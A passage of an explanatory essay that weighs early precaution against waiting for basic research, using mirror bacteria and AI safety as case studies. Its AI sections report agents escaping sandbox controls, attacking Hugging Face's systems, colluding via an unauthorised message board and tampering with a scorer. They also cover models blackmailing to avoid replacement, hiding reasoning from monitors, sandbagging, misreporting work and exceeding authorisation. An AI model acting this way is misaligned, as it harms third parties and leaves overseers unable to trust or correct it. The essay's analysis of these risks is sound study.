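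Meanwhile, the foundation Coefficient Giving was in much the same position as the trustees. It had been collecting information on biological catastrophes since about 2016, and someone there suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt read about immune systems, microbes and their predators rather than trying to build anything, then took his worries to people who knew more than he did, hoping they would tell him he was wrong. In 2022 he spoke to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who put the same questions to ecologists and immunologists, none of whom could find a mistake in Esvelt's reasoning.

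For the trustees, this is perhaps the most useful episode in the history of mirror life. The money funded work on a question that the scientists closest to the technology hadn't seriously asked, although chemists at Purdue University had briefly raised it in 1992. Researchers from fields that had never been part of the project answered it.

### The case against building it

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, make an argument with these steps:

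1. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria or to attack them properly. In experiments, mirror proteins don't reliably lead animals to produce antibodies.
2. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. If it couldn't, they might multiply until the host died.
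3. The viruses and many of the other predators that kill bacteria in nature would have trouble with mirror prey.
4. Mirror bacteria could still eat, because some nutrients have no handedness.
5. So they might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

Nobody has observed any of this in a mirror organism, but there is indirect evidence for the second step. Some children are born without parts of the immune system that recognise microbes, and such children have died young despite antibiotics. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Relman compares a mirror bacterium to the infections that kill these patients, except that everyone would have the deficiency. Like the physicists who looked at white dwarfs, he is using existing cases to judge a hypothetical danger.

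Adamala and colleagues reject using Curtiss's approach to make mirror bacteria that die outside the laboratory. They argue that evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, and that once a weakened version existed, someone else could remove its weaknesses without much trouble or make a new mirror bacterium by the same method. They also think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would not be enough, because nobody could deploy them across the whole planet. They conclude that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

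### The dissent

Some biologists doubt that anyone will be able to make a mirror organism for a very long time. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says making one is far beyond present-day science. Andy Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror organisms were at "position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. Others point out that immune systems already recognise certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms.

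*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest disagreement, from two symposia in Japan. Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, argued that mirror bacteria would adapt slowly because they couldn't swap genes with natural ones. If they couldn't make some essential compound, they would probably die out before they evolved the ability. This argument is strong for feeble mirror bacteria but weaker for a mirror copy of a hardy species that can already make what it needs. Adamala and colleagues think genetic engineers could turn feeble mirror bacteria into hardy ones.

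How much does the uncertainty matter? Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that mirror bacteria could spread as feared, a 1 per cent chance that any would ever escape, and that they would then kill one person in ten. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 0.01 × 800 million = 80,000.

Someone could think the danger very unlikely and still not want to risk it for a new way of making drugs. But one participant in Japan cited the joke about banning "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water, to show that anything sounds dangerous if you list only its hazards. Arguments from small chances of enormous harm can also make anything sound dangerous, as Nordmann would point out.

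Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist at Osaka University, said that a new technology's risks are easy to imagine, while people come to understand its benefits only as they develop it. He is probably right that nobody can list all the benefits yet, but the known ones come mostly from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) concluded that the molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh their benefits for now.

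### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in this debate wants some research on mirror molecules to continue, but they mostly disagree about how far it should go. The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make drugs cheaply in a test tube, but it would also be a big step towards making a mirror cell.

| Research | Adamala and colleagues in 2024 | Other views |
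|---|---|---|
| Single mirror molecules for drugs or research | No new restrictions | Zhu wants guidelines for the health risks of all unnatural molecules, not only mirror ones |
| A mirror ribosome | Not named as a limit | Adamala now sees a natural line here; Zhu thinks it is worth making for medicine |
| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it | Daisuke Kiga of Waseda University would allow fragile artificial mirror cells but control the genes that could make them dangerous |
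| A living mirror bacterium, even a weakened one | Don't permit it | Yoshihiro Shimizu of the research institute RIKEN would let research proceed if containment could guarantee safety |

At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, despite his doubts about the danger. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would rather nobody made one, but he says in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. In Japan, most of the researchers resisted any red line that might include their own work.

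Self-interest doesn't make them wrong, and the people behind the warning have connections of their own. Some of those people set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. Coefficient Giving is among the fund's backers. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

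Both sides agree on one set of experiments, which would expose immune cells or animals to mirror molecules to see how well the cells or animals respond. These experiments don't require a mirror bacterium, and the molecules can't reproduce. Fady's centre has listed questions of this kind that it wants scientists to answer, and many of the Japanese researchers also asked for experiments. An immunologist who had never heard of the warning might do the same work to find out how the body tells one shape from another, so preparation and basic research are hard to tell apart here.

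Preparation and basic research diverge over whether to build mirror life. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that officials at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that we won't understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being". That is an excellent reason to build some if the only aim is to understand it, but anyone trying to prevent harm has reason to accept that some questions will stay unanswered.

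### Deciding not to build

The biologists of 1974 paused their work to find out how to continue, whereas Adamala and colleagues want work towards mirror bacteria to stop for good unless the evidence changes. A decision not to make mirror bacteria adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of them, so it wouldn't be part of a basic research programme on mirror life. The decision did rest on knowledge, mostly about immunity and ecology, but scientists had acquired it without trying to make mirror bacteria, and they didn't need to finish the science of mirror cells first. The policy also resembles differential technological development, because it allows work on the useful molecules to continue while holding back the organism.

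Several institutions have acted on the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders have said they won't pay for work that leads to a mirror organism. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. When Ireland wrote in February 2026, major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium, and Fady was disappointed that they wouldn't agree even to ban work aimed directly at mirror life.

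It is also unclear whether everyone has stopped. The scientists who signed the warning told Ireland that they don't believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and Shimizu has long considered mirror life one of the aims of his field.

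A decision not to build mirror bacteria protects people only if everyone who could build them keeps to it. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to work openly with China. They argue that a government can't wait and adjust its rules as the technology develops, because there may be few warning signs before someone makes the first organism, and it may be too late to contain it afterwards. Participants in Japan mentioned human cloning as a rare case in which an international ban has held, though they thought that ban had been easier to maintain because cloning offered so little benefit. They also warned that governments seldom lift restrictions, citing those on genetically modified organisms. If mirror bacteria are harmless, a lasting restriction may prevent us from ever finding out.

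## AI safety research and AI capability research

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so biologists can't yet check their warnings against a real one. AI researchers can partly check theirs, because people wrote about the dangers of advanced AI years before companies built today's systems. If nobody can prepare for a technology until basic research has explained it, that early work should have turned out useless.

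AI capability research aims to let AI systems do more things or do them better. If safety research is the same activity, safety should improve as systems become more capable, without anyone working on it separately.

### Predictions made before the machines

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its makers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this without disliking people, because it can't win games while switched off and would probably win more with more computers.

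Nick Bostrom extended the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that Fodor criticised. He thought almost any goal would give a machine reasons to survive, to keep the same goal and to gather resources. He also warned that a machine might behave well only until it was too strong for people to stop.

Two years later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot. They mostly had reinforcement learning in mind, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical score, or reward, for the results. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own camera instead of cleaning, which they called reward hacking. It might also knock over a vase because its reward didn't penalize breaking one.

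None of these writers knew how later systems would work, but they could learn from earlier ones. Bostrom describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to design a circuit that oscillates. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. So people who predicted that advanced systems would exploit flaws in how they were scored were partly generalising from simple programs that had already done it.

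### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

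METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to trick or tamper with it. The agents had already found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly predicted that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Fortune (2026) had given a different explanation in July, reporting that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass.

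| Early prediction | What the agents did in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A system will exploit flaws in its score instead of doing the task (Amodei and colleagues) | They cheated, then tried to trick or tamper with the scorer |
| A system will gather resources whatever its goal is (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Some joined the attack to get shared infrastructure or login credentials |
| A system will try to survive (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others |
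| A weak system will pretend to be harmless until it is strong (Bostrom) | They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people |

The prediction about scores held up very well. The one about survival is harder to judge. Bostrom could say that an agent has no reason to save itself if helping the others serves its goal better, but then his argument would fit both survival and self-sacrifice, which makes it a weak prediction.

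Some test results are closer to what Omohundro expected. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put models in fictional companies and found that some would blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran scenarios from that work on a range of models. Mistral Large chose to blackmail someone or leak secrets in 85 per cent of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 per cent. If nearly every goal-seeking machine shares this drive, the rates shouldn't vary this much unless some developers have trained it away.

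The early writers also missed a lot. They imagined a cleaning robot working alone, not one organising a thousand others through a message board. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "absolutely wild" and had surprised her. METR and Redwood saw almost nothing from outside a single week in July, and they inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

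The 2016 paper's correct prediction didn't protect OpenAI either, even though John Schulman, one of the paper's six authors, co-founded the company. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

### Proposals for machines that nobody built

Early technical proposals have mostly held up less well than the predictions. One of them dealt with a machine that might resist being switched off. Suppose the machine values continuing its work at 100 and being shut down at 0. It then gains 100 by disabling the off switch. A designer could add 100 to the value of being shut down, so that the machine gains nothing by interfering. But then it also has no reason to spend effort keeping the switch working or building one into any new machine it makes.

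Nate Soares and three colleagues analysed this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), found this flaw among others, and left the problem unsolved. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Their mathematics assumes a machine with an explicit table or formula for how much it values each outcome. Today's language models have no such table or formula for an engineer to edit. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify which ones represent the value of being shut down.

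Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising a robot for changing its surroundings more than necessary. This is feasible in a small simulated room, where a program can list every object. It is much harder for an agent that writes software, because most of its work involves changing things.

Another of their suggestions needs no theory of the machine. They proposed tripwires, which are flaws that the designers leave open on purpose and watch, so that they find out if a system tries to exploit one. A tripwire works on any system that can take the bait. (In July 2026 the agents set tripwires of their own, to learn about the scorer.)

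The successful prediction relied on only one of the four levels at which people can describe an invention, its function, which here was a machine that pursues a score. The off-switch proposal relied on something close to a detailed design, and its designers guessed wrong. Bouchard's warning about precautions that rely on the wrong theory applies to this kind of work, although in this case the mistake mostly wasted a few researchers' time.

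### Learning from human feedback

Amodei and colleagues also worried that people can't check everything a machine does. They suggested that a system might learn to predict people's judgments from a small number of examples. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, made this work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method had four steps:

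1. A simulated robot moves about, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the clips scores that agree with the person's choices.
4. The robot practises to get high scores from the reward model, and the person compares new clips.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

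e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73 per cent. If the person picks B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, without anyone having to write a formula for a good one.

Companies later used the same method, learning from human feedback, on language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that was not. ChatGPT came out later that year, and the method became a standard way of making AI products useful.

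However much this sped up AI in general, it is the best evidence that AI safety research and capability research overlap. Researchers who wanted machines to do what people mean and companies that wanted products people like ran much the same experiments. But neither group was doing basic research in the OECD's sense, because both had a practical use in mind from the start. They also didn't need to explain how neural networks learn.

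Safety and capability researchers also have reasons to stop at different points. In one early experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because it flattered people too much, and later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Users had noticed and complained, so the company had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Safety researchers also have to look for cases where people approve of something bad and never notice.

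### Do more capable models do better on safety tests?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common AI safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in those results across 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher safety scores meaning safer models, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other, and a figure near zero means they have little or no relation.

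| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It converses well, a common stand-in for alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
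| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of capability correlate with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so the safety tests in the first three rows look like more tests of capability. About half of the safety tests were like this. A company could therefore train a bigger model, score higher and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But on the tests in the last rows, more capable models did worse.

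The result can depend on how researchers measure a property. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One measure of calibration had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy, and another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent. The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards being right. If one model is always 50 per cent sure and right half the time, and another is always 90 per cent sure and right nine times in ten, both are perfectly calibrated. But the simplest form of the Brier score gives the first model 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

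Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems will disappear as models improve. They called alignment theory, the tradition of Omohundro and Bostrom, a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. They acknowledged that speculation can help people spot possible failures, as the prediction about flawed scores did.

The models they tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now obsolete, so these numbers are out of date. Newer studies mostly find that safe behaviour doesn't simply follow from ability. In the 27 models tested for *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), training compute had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy but −0.599 with honesty under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and a tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research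 on AI agents, found that capability and safety only partly improve together, and that safety training had reduced some weaknesses more than greater capability alone would have.

Wang and colleagues, who ran the blackmail scenarios, found that models with more academic knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they increased the sample from 21 models to 40, which is too weak and uncertain to show that knowledge makes models worse. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when they went from seven models (−0.64) to 18 (+0.02). These changes are a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these figures, including those from 2024.

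Results for the newest models are similar. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

A correlation across models doesn't show why the models differ. Companies that spend more on computing may also spend more on safety training, which would make safety seem to follow from capability even though it came from separate work. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, so developers' choices probably matter.

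### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into giving harmful answers. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, reviewers' systems flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI credits new safety training and changes to its training data and grading, which suggests that the improvement took deliberate work and did not simply follow from greater capability.

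Astra is worse than its predecessor in one aspect of safety. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses monitors that check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing.

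If a capable model can hide its reasoning, the evidence for its other improvements is also weaker. The news site Transformer points out that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when somebody is testing it, so it might behave well only during tests. Hidden reasoning would also make investigations harder, since METR and Redwood worked out the July agents' motives by reading their reasoning.

Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI. An attack takes both willingness and skill, so a more skilful model may complete more attacks, and do more harm, even if it is less inclined to start them.

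OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

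Jain also said that the new version showed less "model laziness", the tendency to do less when a task gets difficult. Persistence is useful, but it also makes a model more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask for permission. An engineer who only wanted the model to do more work might have been satisfied with the new version. But being better at finishing tasks didn't make it safer, which fits Leveson's distinction between reliable and safe systems.

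### Automated safety researchers

Capable AI might still help by doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) described a system at Anthropic that tries to do this. They picked ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, they had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small model that had the problem. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

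The score depended on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

If training raises a model's test score from 60 to 70 out of 100, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across the tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.25, but 0.4, 0.4 and 0 give 0, so an automated researcher couldn't succeed by neglecting one of the tests.

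The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also beat the untrained models on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, the best automated method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the people got one attempt and the automated winner was the best of about 150.

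The automated researchers also sometimes tried reward hacking, the problem they were working on. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The study gives only limited support to the claim that preparation depends on basic research. The safety work did depend on earlier work on AI. Nobody could have run the study in 2016, when no model was good enough to do the research and hardly any could flatter or deceive its users. But most of that earlier work was capability research by companies, and the claim is about results that only basic research can supply. The automated researchers found their methods by trying things and measuring the results, and nobody had to explain why the methods worked. They needed a machine to experiment on more than a theory of it,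 which is roughly what Goertzel and Wang expected.

They also depended on earlier safety work. People had already named the ten problems and designed tests for them. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the automated methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the system closed 20.7 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4 per cent, though they tried this only once.

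The study doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because the automated researchers then have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, where each experiment is slow. They think safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

They also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, which ruled out several methods, including some of the human ones. This check was needed because making a model safer is not the same as making it more capable.

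### Will a future AGI resemble these models?

All of this evidence comes from systems that Bouchard doesn't consider close to AGI. If she is right, today's safety research may have the same problem as the mathematics of the off switch, which was sound enough but applied to a machine that nobody built.

Astra is some evidence for her view, because a change in design can quickly make a safety method obsolete. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped Transformers. A Transformer is the standard design for a language model, and a looped one runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the work can happen where nobody can read it. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Monitors that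 read that reasoning would then be useless.

However, machines of very different designs have exploited flawed scores. An evolutionary search program, a simulated robot hand and a thousand language-model agents have little in common except that somebody selected or trained them to do well on some measure. If people build AGI by training it against a score, it will probably have the same tendency, whatever its internal workings. This evidence would count for much less if people instead built AGI by copying a brain or writing rules by hand, but the companies trying hardest to build it are extending the systems they already have.

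Mathers's objection to Bouchard also applies here. If nobody can learn about AGI from current models, basic research on those models won't help either.

Each answer may be right about only part of the evidence. The tendency to exploit scores has persisted through several changes of design, so it will probably persist through the next one. The correlations between safety and capability are unlikely to hold, because Wang and colleagues saw one of them shrink by more than half when they simply added more models. Monitoring a model's written reasoning will work for as long as developers keep that reasoning readable.

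People can partly control whether future AI systems resemble the ones that safety researchers have already studied. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, that others might go further with unreadable reasoning even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Companies could agree on such a standard without a theory of AGI, and it would make future systems more like those already studied.

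## Whether to prepare now or wait until more is known

Even if preparation and basic research are different activities, the trustees might do better to fund the research first. This is the priority claim. People who know how a machine works can aim precautions at the parts that matter, and they are less likely to guard against a machine that nobody ever builds. The risk of waiting is that the research finishes too late to be of use.

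### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

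*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog. The harms are well known today, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, which he called corrigible, rather than rely on better forecasting. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon put it right. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power, large irrigation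 schemes and the space shuttle.

The trustees could follow much of this advice without a theory of how the machine works. For instance, they could refuse to support any plan that made a whole country's electricity supply depend on a single prototype.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without making some prediction. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. The mistakes might also be trivial, and then the money spent on correcting them quickly would be wasted. He concludes that developers should always include some corrigible options among those they pursue, but needn't make every technology corrigible.

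Croy is right that Collingridge can't do without prediction, but the prediction can be quite rough. Someone who buys a fire extinguisher has to believe that a fire is possible and would be expensive, but doesn't have to know which room it will start in. Croy himself thinks that for most technologies, what we know lies somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. In 1990, for example, people could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have foreseen those of petrol cars.

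*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds it real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways that regulators already know how to limit, such as through smoke, waste or energy use. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers can't calculate every way a system might fail, but they can build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment.

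Even in the successful cases, control usually came late. For example, people put millions of polluting cars on the road and reduced their emissions afterwards. Acting late was good enough only because the damage built up gradually and nature could mostly recover from it.

### Turbojets and aeroplanes

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known argument for waiting. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has made a similar point by imagining somebody in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if they had concentrated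 on safety first.

LeCun chose a poor year for his example, because an engineer in 1930 could have looked at Frank Whittle's drawings of a turbojet and asked what might go wrong. Whittle, an officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on the design in January of that year. He first ran a turbojet in 1937, and a German jet aircraft flew in 1939.

One answer was that the spinning parts might burst. The stress in a thin spinning ring is

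stress = density × (speed of the rim)².

The stress in a spinning steel ring whose rim moves at 300 metres a second is about 700 million newtons per square metre, more than ordinary structural steel can bear. If the rim goes 10 per cent faster, the stress rises by 21 per cent. Engineers had used steam turbines since the 1880s and knew that turbine wheels could burst, so they could have recommended a strong casing, a second engine, and no passenger seats in line with the wheel.

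| Danger | What people knew by 1930 | What an accident taught them later |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel bursts | Steam turbine wheels had burst | Fragments can disable all of an airliner's hydraulic systems at once (Iowa, 1989) |
| Metal cracks under repeated loads | Railway axles had cracked this way | Cracks can start at openings in a pressurised cabin after about a thousand flights (the Comet, 1954) |
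| Birds hit the aircraft | A gull had brought down a pilot in 1912 | A flock can rob several turbine engines of power during take-off (Boston, 1960) |

The general danger was knowable in each case, but the details depended on designs that didn't exist yet. LeCun's best example is the Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, until it split at the corner of a window. The manufacturer had tested for this kind of cracking, but on a section it had already put under very high pressure. That happened to strengthen the metal around the windows, so the section lasted far longer than a real cabin.

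More research on turbojets would not have prevented the Comet crashes, because the cabin failed, not the engines. The cabin had to be pressurised because jets are most economical at high altitudes. The Comet is therefore evidence for learning from experience, but not for spending the money on the science of the engine first.

Zuckerberg's history is less accurate. Otto Lilienthal, the most famous glider pilot of the 1890s, died in 1896 after he lost control of his glider and fell. The Wright brothers knew about his death and regarded control as the main unsolved problem of flight. They spent three seasons, from 1900 to 1902, on gliders without engines, mostly flying low over sand. They put the elevator, the surface that tips the nose up or down, at the front, partly because they hoped it would prevent a dive like Lilienthal's. They could control a glider in all three directions by the end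 of 1902, and they waited until then to build an aircraft with an engine.

The Wrights had therefore dealt with the most important safety problem before the first powered flight. They also needed control to fly at all, so this work made the aeroplane both possible and safer, much as Russell says about bridges. They didn't solve every safety problem. In 1908 a propeller cracked on an aeroplane Orville was flying, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died in the crash. Preparing early doesn't mean waiting for complete safety, though Zuckerberg is right that nobody would have flown if the Wrights had waited for it.

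Critics of these analogies also point to survivorship bias. Jets and aeroplanes come to mind because they became safe enough that people still fly in them. Someone who picked hydrogen airships or leaded petrol would reach the opposite conclusion. To find out how often safety work can be postponed, you would need a list of technologies drawn up before anybody knew how they would turn out.

Another reply is that a society can learn from an accident only if it survives. Suppose a technology has five hidden faults and people discover each one through an accident. With aeroplanes, people die in these accidents, but others fix the faults. If each accident instead had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

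LeCun also told the BBC that if you realise something isn't safe, you just don't build it. Following that rule requires someone to find out that it isn't safe before it exists, which is an argument for doing some of the work early.

### How much to spend now

In December 2025 Bouchard summed up her view of precaution in three points. The chance of AGI within ten years is much less than 0.05 per cent. People don't know enough about how anyone will build it to prepare usefully. And preparation becomes so much more valuable as knowledge grows that money spent later does vastly more good. (In February 2026 she lowered the first figure to much less than 0.01 per cent.)

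To see what follows from her third point, suppose the trustees can spend their ten million dollars now or save it for ten years, when each dollar will buy 100 times as much protection. With probability *p*, the machine arrives before the ten years are up and the savings are useless.

A dollar spent now buys one unit of protection, and a saved dollar buys 100 × (1 − *p*) units on average, where *p* is the probability that the machine comes first. If every unit does as much good as the one before, the trustees should save everything unless *p* is above 99 per cent. Even if *p* were 90 per cent, they would save it all and have a 90 per cent chance of ending up with no protection.

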